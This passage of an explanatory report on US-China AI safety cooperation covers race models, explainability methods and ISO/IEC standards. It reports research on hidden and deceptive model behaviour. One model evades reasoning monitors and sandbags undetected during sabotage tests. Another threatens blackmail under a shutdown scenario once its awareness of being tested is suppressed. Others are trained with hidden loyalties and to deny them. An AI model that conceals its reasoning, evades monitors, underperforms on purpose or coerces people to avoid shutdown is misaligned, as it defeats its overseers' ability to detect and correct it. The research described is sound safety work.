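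Suppose Chinese companies feel safer with the technique and release their agents sooner, with less testing, so that the probability of an accident falls by only a tenth of a percentage point (q = 0.001). The gain drops to 1 while the loss is still 2, so the United States should keep the technique to itself. Sharing breaks even at q = 0.002.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones to replace them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about how fast to develop AI, says nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger of catastrophe. Without that measurement, q is a guess. People also disagree about V. An official who thinks the lead is America's main protection might value a month at 20 units instead of 4, and would refuse to share even in the more hopeful case, because the loss would be 10 units.

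The rule works best for the risk of advancing the rival in particular. Research that improves everyone's AI equally leaves the lead unchanged, so k is zero, but it could also make accidents more likely. In that case q is negative and sharing would still be a net loss. A government would also have to add the harm from exposed secrets and sabotage to the right-hand side.

For a meter that measures computing power, k is probably close to zero. But the meter would make China's AI safer only if the two governments agreed on limits it could be used to check, and they have not agreed on any.

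### Would a safer rival take more risks?

The Chinese companies that release their agents sooner are an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive model of this effect in AI competition. Robert Trager, a co-author of the Bucknall paper, developed the underlying model with Nicholas Emery-Xu and others.

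In ordinary life, risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit. Cyclists may ride faster with a helmet on, but the helmet still helps. In a race between AI companies, risk compensation can cancel all of the benefit, because a company that uses its extra safety to build something more powerful may beat its competitors. Modeling Cooperation adds that in the model, a safety improvement can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and it considers this "highly unlikely" in practice.

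*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, applies the idea to states. In its model, two states race to field a powerful technology, and one is ahead. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, field a weaker version that it understands well, or field the most powerful version it can. The last option is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

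In one of their examples, the states are only mildly hostile. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it, both states always choose it. At slightly higher risks the state that is behind prefers to wait, and above about 20% the leader waits too. A discovery that lowers the risk from just over 17% to just under it makes a disaster more likely overall, because neither state then holds back. A much bigger improvement would still make the race safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar result, in which rivals can race for ever if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk rules out racing.

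Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are more likely to help when the rivals are more hostile. Very hostile rivals tend to deploy the most dangerous version of the technology anyway, so making it safer doesn't lead them to switch to a riskier one. This challenges the common view that countries should share safety methods only with friends, although hostility itself also makes the race more dangerous.

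Risk compensation affects q. Sharing can also change how careful the *leader* is, because it may shrink the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study two states that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, where 1 means no chance of disaster if that state wins. More safety means less performance in the race. If both states know how capable the other is, and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is

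s = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Enmity, also a number up to 1, is how much a state minds losing to its rival. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If shared research halves the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level drops to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. The real risks may be very different, but the model supports the opponents' claim that a smaller lead would push American companies to take fewer safety precautions.

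Stafford and colleagues find the opposite when the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable. The state that is behind then gambles on risky AI because it expects to lose otherwise, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and reports that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is only weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason to doubt that a longer American lead would always make the race safer.

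Joint evaluations would also show each side how capable the other's models are. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut back sharply on safety when they learn that they are close. On balance, this knowledge makes the race safer, except when a tiny advantage is enough to decide it.

A leader might also give away knowledge deliberately, in exchange for something. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other state stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. They compare it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states get help with civilian nuclear power and promise not to build weapons. The other state can start racing again if the help stops, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. When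 winning matters a great deal, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In such a deal on AI, k would be what China receives in return for restraint, but neither government's list of outcomes from September 2026 includes any restraint on AI development.

Whether Chinese companies would take more risks if safety methods improved depends on how much they are holding back now. According to Modeling Cooperation, a company that already builds the most powerful system it can has no more performance to gain by taking risks, so a safety improvement only makes its products safer. Chinese laboratories that are short of advanced chips may be close to this point, though they could still release models sooner by testing them less. Anthropic has more room to speed up, since better safeguards might lead it to release a model like Mythos to the public earlier.

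## What joint explainability research would require

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate the risks of joint explainability research. Those risks depend largely on how much access to a model the researchers need. Some methods require only the model's answers, but others require its weights.

### Changing the input

The air-defence model recommends firing if an aircraft's transponder is silent or its course is inbound. When both are true, changing one line at a time fails to show that either matters, because the other is still enough to trigger the recommendation.

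A better method is to start with a report that has neither line, add the lines one by one in different orders, and average how much each line changes the output. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Let 1 mean "fire" and 0 mean "don't fire". If the analyst adds the silent transponder first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and adding the course then changes nothing. In the opposite order, the course changes the output from 0 to 1 and the transponder changes nothing. Each line scores (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, so the two lines correctly get equal credit.

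With longer reports, analysts try only a sample of the possible orders. They must also decide what to put in place of a missing line. A radar report with no course may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the gap itself may change the model's output.

This method needs only a model's outputs, so a Chinese team could use it on a closed American model through the company's ordinary service, if the company gave it access. But the team would have to send thousands of nearly identical reports, which the company might mistake for an attempt to distill the model.

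An analyst who has the weights can instead calculate how much a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the output. This is much faster because one calculation covers every line. In the air-defence case, though, both lines could score close to zero, because each is enough to trigger the recommendation on its own, so a tiny change to the other makes no difference.

Both versions show which lines mattered, but not what the model did with them.

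### Reading the written reasoning

A model's reasoning text seems to explain in plain words how the model reached its answer. To test how complete this explanation is, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the text includes the hint when the model follows it.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. They followed the hint in 10,506 of about 35,000 responses. Young then searched those 10,506 responses for telltale words such as "professor" or "leaked".

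In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read the reasoning would therefore have found a mention in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for someone who read only the answers.

DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 23.7% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 92.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the hint 819 times and mentioned it in none of those answers.

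Searching for words is a crude test, because a model can paraphrase a hint or use a word like "source" for some other reason. Young also reports that the choice of scoring method alone can shift such results by up to 30 percentage points. According to Young, in an earlier test by Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them, with disclosure as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Young's figures are higher, but they don't show that models have improved, because the two studies measured disclosure differently.

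Newer evidence suggests that reasoning text is becoming less useful in the strongest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

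The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide its behaviour, so they don't show that it usually does so. OpenAI also says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the company still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

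### Finding features inside the model

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list.

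A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of those activations that ideally corresponds to one concept.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and the dictionary had three features: "aircraft" = (1, 0), "silence" = (0, 1) and "expected attack" = (0.6, 0.8). The list (3, 4) equals 3 × "aircraft" + 4 × "silence", but it also equals 5 × "expected attack". A basic sparse autoencoder learns to minimise

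error in rebuilding the list + λ × sum of the feature strengths

where λ is a number that controls how strongly it favours short descriptions. Both descriptions rebuild the list perfectly. The strengths add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the autoencoder prefers "expected attack".

In practice, features don't come with names. Researchers collect the texts in which a feature is most active and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. To check the label, they can change the feature's strength inside the model:

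new list = old list + α × feature direction

A negative α suppresses the feature. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that answered an English request partly in Chinese. The team found a highly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English. This is better evidence of what the feature does than a label alone, because suppressing it had the effect we would expect from the label.

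Researchers need a model's weights for this work and a large amount of text to run through the model. They don't need its original training data, but they need to share the text they use if others are to repeat their work. Alibaba trained its autoencoders on in-house data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a separate set of autoencoders for Qwen models, built with a public dataset to make them easier to reproduce.

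### Tracing how features combine

A feature for "expected attack" could be active without affecting the recommendation to fire. Researchers check whether it affects the recommendation by tracing how features in one layer influence features in later layers.

Researchers can use a transcoder to trace how a model reaches a recommendation. A transcoder uses a few features to predict what one of the model's processing blocks will do to the numbers it receives, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the numbers at one point in the model. Researchers can then look for a path, such as one from "senior officer's note" to "expected attack" to "fire", and suppress each step in turn to see whether the recommendation changes.

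Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took another approach with Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the numbers there would affect the words the model was likely to produce later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. They used these averages to turn the numbers at a given layer into a list of words that the model was more likely to produce, even if it never produced them.

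In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it did appear in readings of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the pattern was a step in working out the answer.

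A more worrying result came from a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never blackmailed him, but its internal readings included "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. American and Chinese testers who saw only the outputs could have agreed that the model was safe without learning that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

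The method works best for concepts that fit into a single word or word fragment, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool that captures only part of what the model is doing.

| Method | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Outputs, or weights for the faster version | What the model did with the input |
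| Reading the reasoning | The full reasoning text | Influences that the text leaves out |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights and a large amount of text | Concepts missing from the dictionary |
| Tracing features | Weights | Other routes to the same output |

To explain why a model learned to work as it does, researchers would also need the training data.

### Do auditors need the weights?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much inside access helps an auditor find hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess.

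The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which did not use the weights. With this tool, a second model wrote diverse text openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders, which use the weights, provided little benefit on any type of model.

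Access to a model's internals helped more with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% with tools for examining internals. The gain was almost zero for models that had learned from example conversations.

Judging by these results, a Chinese team could learn a lot about an American model without having its weights. But the team would need more than a public chat window, because the best tool requires the developer to turn off the chat format. A company could allow this without handing over any weights.

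The study may also underestimate the value of inside access. The auditor was a small AI model working alone, and it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. Experienced people might do better with the same evidence. The study also came out before Gurnee and colleagues published their method.

Auditors who rely on outputs also need the model to say something revealing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with deliberately planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model voiced its bias and how often an auditor without access to the model's internals identified it. The case for inspecting the weights is therefore stronger for models that rarely mention what influences them, and Astra may be becoming such a model.

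### Open-weight models as shared research material

Researchers in each country already study the other's open-weight models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), working mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained 256 sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with two dictionary sizes for each place. The team published all of them so that other researchers would not have to repeat the work.

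In the other direction, Young tested DeepSeek and Qwen models at the University of Nevada. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, released Qwen models with the same hidden behaviours as their Llama models. Americans can also use Alibaba's tools for Qwen. Anthropic has published the code for its new method, and a public website demonstrates it on open-weight models.

None of this required an agreement between the two governments. He et al. hoped that shared tools would become a "common language" for the field, and to some extent they have. But teams mostly download what others have released and then work separately.

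Research on open models leaves out the closed frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have built sparse autoencoders with millions of features for their own models, and outsiders can't check them. A Chinese scientist can try Anthropic's new method on an open Qwen model, but can't confirm what Anthropic says it found in Claude. American scientists likewise can't confirm any findings Alibaba reports about its closed Qwen3-Max.

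Findings from open-weight models may not carry over to frontier models. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, and the largest model in *Qwen-Scope* has about 35 billion. Astra differs from its predecessor in how much it reveals in its reasoning, so it could easily differ from a small Qwen model in other ways. A project on a stronger open model, such as Kimi K3, would come closer to the frontier but need much more computing power.

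### What a rival could gain

Explainability research can reduce the amount of data needed to improve a model. In one experiment, *Qwen-Scope* compared ways of training a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. After training on 8,000 ordinary safety examples, the model responded correctly 71.75% of the time. The team replaced half of these examples with ones written to activate safety-related features that the existing data had missed. Accuracy rose to 77.75%, close to the 78.75% the model reached with 120,000 ordinary examples.

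The large apparent gain in safety came from harmless requests, which the model wrongly refused 20.5% of the time, down from 34.5%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. The method had made the model more useful without making it harder to misuse, which an opponent of joint research could fairly call capability leakage.

The Qwen team also tried using features to produce better training answers, but found that this was not enough for problems requiring several precise steps of reasoning. The tools were better at fixing specific faults, such as mixing languages or repeating text endlessly. They would help a rival polish its product, but there is little sign that they would make the product much more intelligent.

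A model's internals can also reveal how its developer trained it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which simple interpretability tools uncovered some of the material researchers had used to retrain their models. A company that gave a rival access to a closed model's internals would risk exposing training methods it had spent heavily on, even if it never discussed them. The developer of an open-weight model already took that risk when it released the weights.

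Knowing which internal patterns lead a model to refuse a request could help someone weaken the refusal. The added risk is smaller for open-weight models, since people already remove their safeguards by other means. The risk for closed models would be greatest if someone stole the weights. Partners in a joint project could agree in advance not to publish, or even look for, the patterns behind refusals to help with weapons.

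A developer who knows how an inspection tool works could train a model to look good under it. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even without interruptions, and words like "honest" appeared in readings of its internal activity. Suppressing those patterns undid most of the improvement, so in this case the readings reflected a real change. But another developer might try to produce the same readings without improving the model's behavior. If the two governments ever used such tools to check each other's models, they would need to test the tools against deliberate cheating.

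### Military decision aids

A commander has an unusually strong reason to want an explanation. If an air-defence model recommends firing because a senior officer predicted an attack in a note, the officer on duty should know that the radar data alone did not justify the recommendation.

The same explanation would help an enemy. An air force that knew the model treated a silent transponder as the main sign of hostility could leave its transponders on during an attack. If it knew that predictions of an attack made the model more likely to fire, it could plant false warnings and provoke the defenders into shooting down an airliner.

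Rival armies are unlikely to share explanations of the AI systems they use. Yet each would be safer if the other's officers could recognise a bad recommendation from their own AI systems, since a mistaken shot could start a war. The armies could share methods for testing explanations without sharing the results of tests on real military systems.

For example, American and Chinese researchers could write 100 fictional radar reports for which an open-weight model gives 20 wrong recommendations. One group of retired officers would see only the recommendations, a second would also see the model's written reasoning, and a third would instead see the lines of each report that most influenced the recommendation. Suppose the officers approved 12 of the 20 mistakes with no explanation, 15 with the written reasoning and 7 with the key lines. Both countries would learn that fluent reasoning can make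 officers less careful, without revealing anything about their own air defences.

Sun is cautious about military cooperation, but one of his proposals would fit such a study. He wants the two countries to break conflict scenarios down into individual decisions and identify the risks of using AI in each. He also wants retired officers to discuss risk assessment and crisis decisions in Track 2 talks.

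If DeepSeek models coordinate the Chinese army's unmanned vehicles, as Anthropic says, a joint study of what causes errors in such a model might also show how to disrupt the vehicles. The US military could already do that research alone because the models' weights are open, but Beijing would have little reason to help. Researchers on a joint project would do better to choose a model and a task with no known military use.

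### A joint project on an open-weight model

In a hypothetical project, an American university and a Chinese one study a small Qwen model that uses doctors' letters to mark hospital referrals as urgent or routine. They test whether a senior doctor's offhand remark can change the model's decision, and whether the model's explanation mentions the remark when it does.

Both teams download the same version of the model. Each writes 1,000 letters about invented patients who need urgent care, the Americans in English and the Chinese in Chinese. They run every letter through the model twice, once as written and once with the sentence "The consultant thinks this can wait" added.

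Suppose that in English the remark changes 200 recommendations from urgent to routine, and that it appears in the model's reasoning in 150 of those cases. In the other 50, a doctor reading the reasoning couldn't tell that the remark had affected the recommendation.

The American team next finds a feature that becomes more active when the remark is present. When they suppress it, 160 of the 200 recommendations go back to urgent. As a check, they suppress randomly chosen features by the same amount, and ten go back. The feature therefore has a specific effect on these decisions.

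Suppose the remark also changes 200 recommendations in Chinese, but suppressing the same feature restores only 60 of them. Similarly, *Qwen-Scope* found that features for detecting abusive text in English worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Chinese. The Chinese team would then search for features the Americans had missed, with help from doctors who know how a Chinese consultant might hint that a case isn't serious.

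The teams could do nearly all the work up to this point separately and exchange results, but the last stage needs both teams. Each team secretly trains a bad habit, such as favouring one brand of drug, into 20 copies of the model and gives the copies to the other team without the training data. The other team has a week to find the habits by chatting with the models and another week to examine their weights. It records its guesses before learning the answers.

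| | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | English letters; its method of searching for features; 20 altered models | Chinese letters and medical advice; its own search method; 20 altered models |
| Learns | Whether its methods work in Chinese; which habits it failed to find | Whether its methods work in English; which habits it failed to find |
| Withholds | Everything about closed American models; real patient records | Alibaba's in-house training data; real patient records |

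If a team found 15 of the 20 habits its rival had chosen, the rival would have good evidence that the team's methods work, because it already knew the answers. A published paper provides somewhat weaker evidence because its authors set their own test.

Each side would give something away. The teams would gain practical skill in telling meaningful features from noise, one of the tasks the agent in *AuditBench* struggled with. Alibaba would get a free list of faults in its model, but any American company that uses Qwen would get the same list. These gains are modest compared with what both sides have already published.

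The teams still wouldn't know whether an offhand remark sways GPT-6 Astra in the same way. OpenAI could run their letters through Astra, apply their method to its internals and send back only the scores. That would keep Astra's weights secret, but the Chinese team would have to trust OpenAI's results.

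## Technical standards for explainability and safety

If OpenAI ran the hospital letters through Astra and sent back only scores, the Chinese team would need to know what OpenAI had counted as an explanation and how it had scored one. Such questions can be settled in advance by technical standards, which are published specifications of terms, methods or requirements agreed in a recognised body. Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

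American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together, and they have continued while their governments argued about chips.

### How an international standard is made

The rival powers share a committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and IEC are international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 47 countries vote in JTC 1 and more than 4,500 experts take part in its work. The American standards body ANSI provides the secretariat for both JTC 1 and SC 42. JTC 1 agreed to revise its vocabulary of information technology at its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary 10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025).

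A full international standard goes through these steps:

1. A country or a group of experts proposes a subject, usually with an editor in mind. The national bodies vote on whether to start.
2. Experts in a working group write a draft.
3. The national bodies on the committee comment, and the working group goes through the comments until it reaches consensus.
4. ISO sends the revised draft to all its national members for a 12-week vote.
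5. The organisations publish the text, sometimes after a further vote.

Neither the United States nor China can block an ISO text alone. In the 12-week vote, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 30 committee members vote and nobody else does, a draft with 22 votes in favour and eight against has 73% support but fails, because 27% of the votes are negative. It would pass if one of the eight voted in favour instead.

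Rival powers have disagreed at the earlier steps. At an October 2024 meeting in Versailles, the United States and Britain objected to a ballot on a Chinese-led proposal for describing machine-learning models. Seven other countries abstained, but the committee approved the ballot, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The United States also objected to three proposals with Indian editors at the same meeting, so its vote is poor evidence of hostility to China.

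Chinese experts have led some of the committee's work on safety. Xiaoqi Cao edited a 2024 specification on how people can keep control of automated AI systems. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) describes how a newer project on human oversight, with a Japanese editor, builds on the specification's technical groundwork and terms.

### The explainability specification

SC 42's document on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, is a technical specification, which can be published without a vote of all ISO's members. It still took more than four and a half years. The earliest date in AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254* is 11 February 2021. The working group aimed to publish by the end of 2023 and later got a nine-month extension, to November 2024. Filip reports that the group had reached "strong consensus" on the comments but that complicated revisions and editorial problems slowed it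 down. ISO published the specification in September 2025.

Jaeho Lee of South Korea edited the specification, and David Filip of Ireland led the working group. The committee's resolutions don't record which countries wrote which passages, so they don't show how much the United States or China contributed. INCITS, the American body for information technology standards, has since adopted the text unchanged (*Information technology*, 2026).

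ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. The audience matters because people want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find bugs, a user wants to know how far to rely on the system, and a company may have to show a regulator that it has obeyed the law.

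The specification sorts the methods into four families:

- testing a system in detail and studying its errors
- examining a model after its developer has trained it
- building a model from parts that people can understand
- designing the system or its task so that it produces an explanation along with the answer.

All of this is guidance. The text describes a "non-exhaustive" list of methods and sets no minimum level of explainability, so the developer of the air-defence model couldn't fail to comply with it. According to Filip's report, the working group still needs standards with verifiable requirements.

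Outside ISO, IEEE has also published a guide to designing explainable AI systems, IEEE 2894-2024. IEEE is a professional association whose members are engineers and companies, not countries. Lixin Fan of the Chinese online bank WeBank chaired the working group that wrote the guide. It makes recommendations, so it doesn't fill the gap in requirements either.

### A reason that need not be the real one

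Experts who agree to "explain" a decision may be committing to different things. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification distinguishes a *rationale*, the information on which a system based its decision, from a *justification*, information that would be enough to reach that decision, whether or not it influenced the system. The draft allows an explanation to express either one.

Suppose the air-defence model recommended firing because of a senior officer's note, though the radar data would have supported the same recommendation. Telling the officer on duty only about the radar data gives a justification, while telling them about the note gives a rationale. Both count as explanations under the draft's terms, but only the rationale correctly states why the model recommended firing.

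A justification can still be useful. A doctor deciding whether a referral is urgent may care more about whether there are good medical grounds than about how the model found them. But a safety researcher who wants to predict the model's behavior needs the rationale. An American team that reported rationales and a Chinese team that reported justifications could both use the draft's terms correctly and still produce results that can't be compared.

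### Why explainability has no agreed measure

The draft defines two qualities that researchers could try to measure. *Behavioural accuracy* is how closely the system's actual decisions match those that an explanation would lead to. *Simulatability* is how well people can apply the stated criteria in their heads and get the system's output.

An explanation's accuracy and its ease of use can conflict. Suppose the rule "fire if the transponder is silent" predicts the model's recommendation for 80 out of 100 radar reports, and an officer can apply it in seconds. A rule with 40 conditions predicts 98 of them, but nobody could use it under pressure. An auditor would probably prefer the long rule and the officer the short one, so no formula for combining accuracy and ease of use into one score would suit both.

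A high score also doesn't prove that an explanation identifies the real cause. If every test aircraft with a silent transponder was also inbound, a rule about transponders could match the model's output perfectly even if the model used only course data.

An explanation's effect also depends on who reads it. The draft's annex on limitations covers over-interpretation, information overload and explanations that are too persuasive. An explanation that works for an engineer might therefore mislead a tired officer. Young noted that even the answer to the much narrower question of whether a model mentions a hint can depend heavily on the scoring method.

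An agreed measure would be more valuable to a joint project than another list of methods. But before a committee can adopt a measure, researchers have to find a test that gives similar results in different laboratories.

### What the national texts ask for

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should give reasons for its outputs, and that those reasons should be correct and understandable to the intended audience. The system should also work only within the conditions it was designed for, or when confidence in its output is high enough.

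The agency's broader AI Risk Management Framework followed in 2023, with a supplement on generative AI in 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the framework as the most robust American approach to governing AI, but notes that it is voluntary and offers limited guidance on dealing with the risks it helps identify.

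China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out in 2024, and version 2.0 followed in 2025. The 2024 version treats poor explainability as a risk that comes from the models themselves. It calls for developers to keep improving explainability and to clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning and outputs.

The American principles and the 2024 Chinese framework both state that an explanation should accurately reflect how the system produced its output. This makes an explanation closer to a rationale than a justification, which is a stricter standard than the ISO/IEC draft's definition.

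NIST's principles leave the form of the explanation open, so a company could try to meet them without revealing how its model is built. The Chinese framework, by contrast, includes the model's internal structure among the things to explain. A company with a closed model could find that uncomfortable, although the framework is guidance, not law. Neither American nor Chinese developers can yet give a complete and accurate account of how a large language model reached an answer.

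SC 42 has paid more attention to the American text. Filip's report says that the working group looked for gaps in its programme by comparing it with NIST's framework, the European Union's AI Act and Singapore's guidance. The report doesn't list a Chinese text, but it dates from October 2024, only weeks after China published the first version of its framework.

### One word for safety and security

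The ISO/IEC draft lists safety and security as separate parts of trustworthiness, but Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both. Chinese engineers can specify which they mean by adding another word. *Gongneng anquan* is functional safety, which concerns dangerous malfunctions, and *xinxi anquan* is information security. The title of China's framework uses *anquan* alone, and the document covers both accidents and attacks.

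The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and this ambiguity could cause trouble in a research agreement. If the two governments promised to exchange methods for testing AI *anquan*, American officials might expect to discuss whether a medical model recommends dangerous doses. Chinese officials might also expect to discuss how data centres keep hackers out, which the Americans would regard as secret. Each side could then, in good faith, accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The simplest remedy is to name the events the agreement covers, such as a wrong dose or a stolen password, instead of relying on either word.

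English has similar problems. The ISO/IEC draft gives "black box" two meanings. In one, outsiders can see only a system's outputs. In the other, the system's decisions can't be understood from its structure, even by someone who can see all of it. Kimi K3 is a black box only in the second sense, because anyone with its weights can look inside but may not understand what they find. The draft suggests "closed box" and "opaque box" instead.

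"Explainability" and "interpretability" have equally unsettled meanings. NIST's framework uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for what its output means to the user, while TS 6254 uses "explainability" to cover both. Filip's report lists coordinating these terms and "transparency" among the working group's main problems. Even experts who have worked together for years therefore often disagree about terms, and a committee that can publish definitions is well suited to reducing that disagreement.

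### Whose companies benefit?

Governments and companies also use standards to gain an advantage. If a standard requires a technique that one company has patented, its competitors may have to pay for a license or redesign their products.

Trade law can strengthen the effect. A World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to stop them favouring their own companies. But Bucknall and colleagues argue that this gives Chinese actors cover to impose standards from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, on foreign companies in China. They say that Chinese actors largely pushed those standards through and benefit from them.

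Bucknall and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Chinese misuse of the process is "more the exception than the rule" and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. This is a general judgement based on another work, and they do not count cases themselves. The Versailles meeting is consistent with it, since China had to put its proposal to the same kind of ballot as everyone else.

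Companies have little to gain from controlling TS 6254. It doesn't require any particular method, and when it was published, ISO and IEC had received no notice of a patent needed to use it. Companies would have more to gain from a future standard that required one particular test, and would fight harder over it.

An American company that dislikes working with Chinese competitors can also develop standards in another group. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that it competes with hundreds of industry groups, which often seem faster and usually publish their documents for free, whereas TS 6254 costs 204 Swiss francs. If American companies wrote their important AI standards in groups without Chinese members, the shared committee could lose much of its influence even if it kept meeting.

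In 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which companies may not supply controlled technology without a licence. Engineers then worried that explaining a technique at a standards meeting Huawei attended could count as an illegal export. Some American companies held back, which risked leaving Huawei with more influence over the standards.

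In June 2020 the US Commerce Department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to other organisations on its Entity List. More sensitive technology still required a licence, so the exemption helped discussions of definitions and common methods more than discussions of how to protect advanced systems.

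### Do standards count as research?

Experts from different countries collaborated on TS 6254, but their work was hardly research. Like the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rated least risky, the document mostly organises existing knowledge. Politics can affect such work more easily than ordinary research because the experts are choosing rules as well as reporting facts.

The line is less clear when a standard contains a test. One of ISO/IEC JTC 1's examples is a standard for estimating how long data on an optical disc will last. To write such a standard, engineers have to know whether different laboratories get the same result using its method.

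American and Chinese laboratories could do the same for explainability. Suppose each tests the same Qwen model for how often its written explanation leaves out something that changed its answer. One laboratory finds omissions in 20% of cases and the other in 35%. They exchange procedures and discover that only the first accepted vague paraphrases. After they agree on a rule for paraphrases, both repeat the test and get about 30%. They can then offer their shared method to SC 42 as the basis for a standard.

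Developing security standards could also require research, but the subject is more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could study how to protect model weights and how an outsider could confirm the protection without seeing the weights. Countries have already agreed on security requirements for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own designs private. For AI, the partners would have to discuss general methods without revealing weaknesses in the systems that protect their own models. Because of that risk, opponents would have good reason to prefer a less sensitive project, such as one on paraphrases.

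### A common definition of an AI incident

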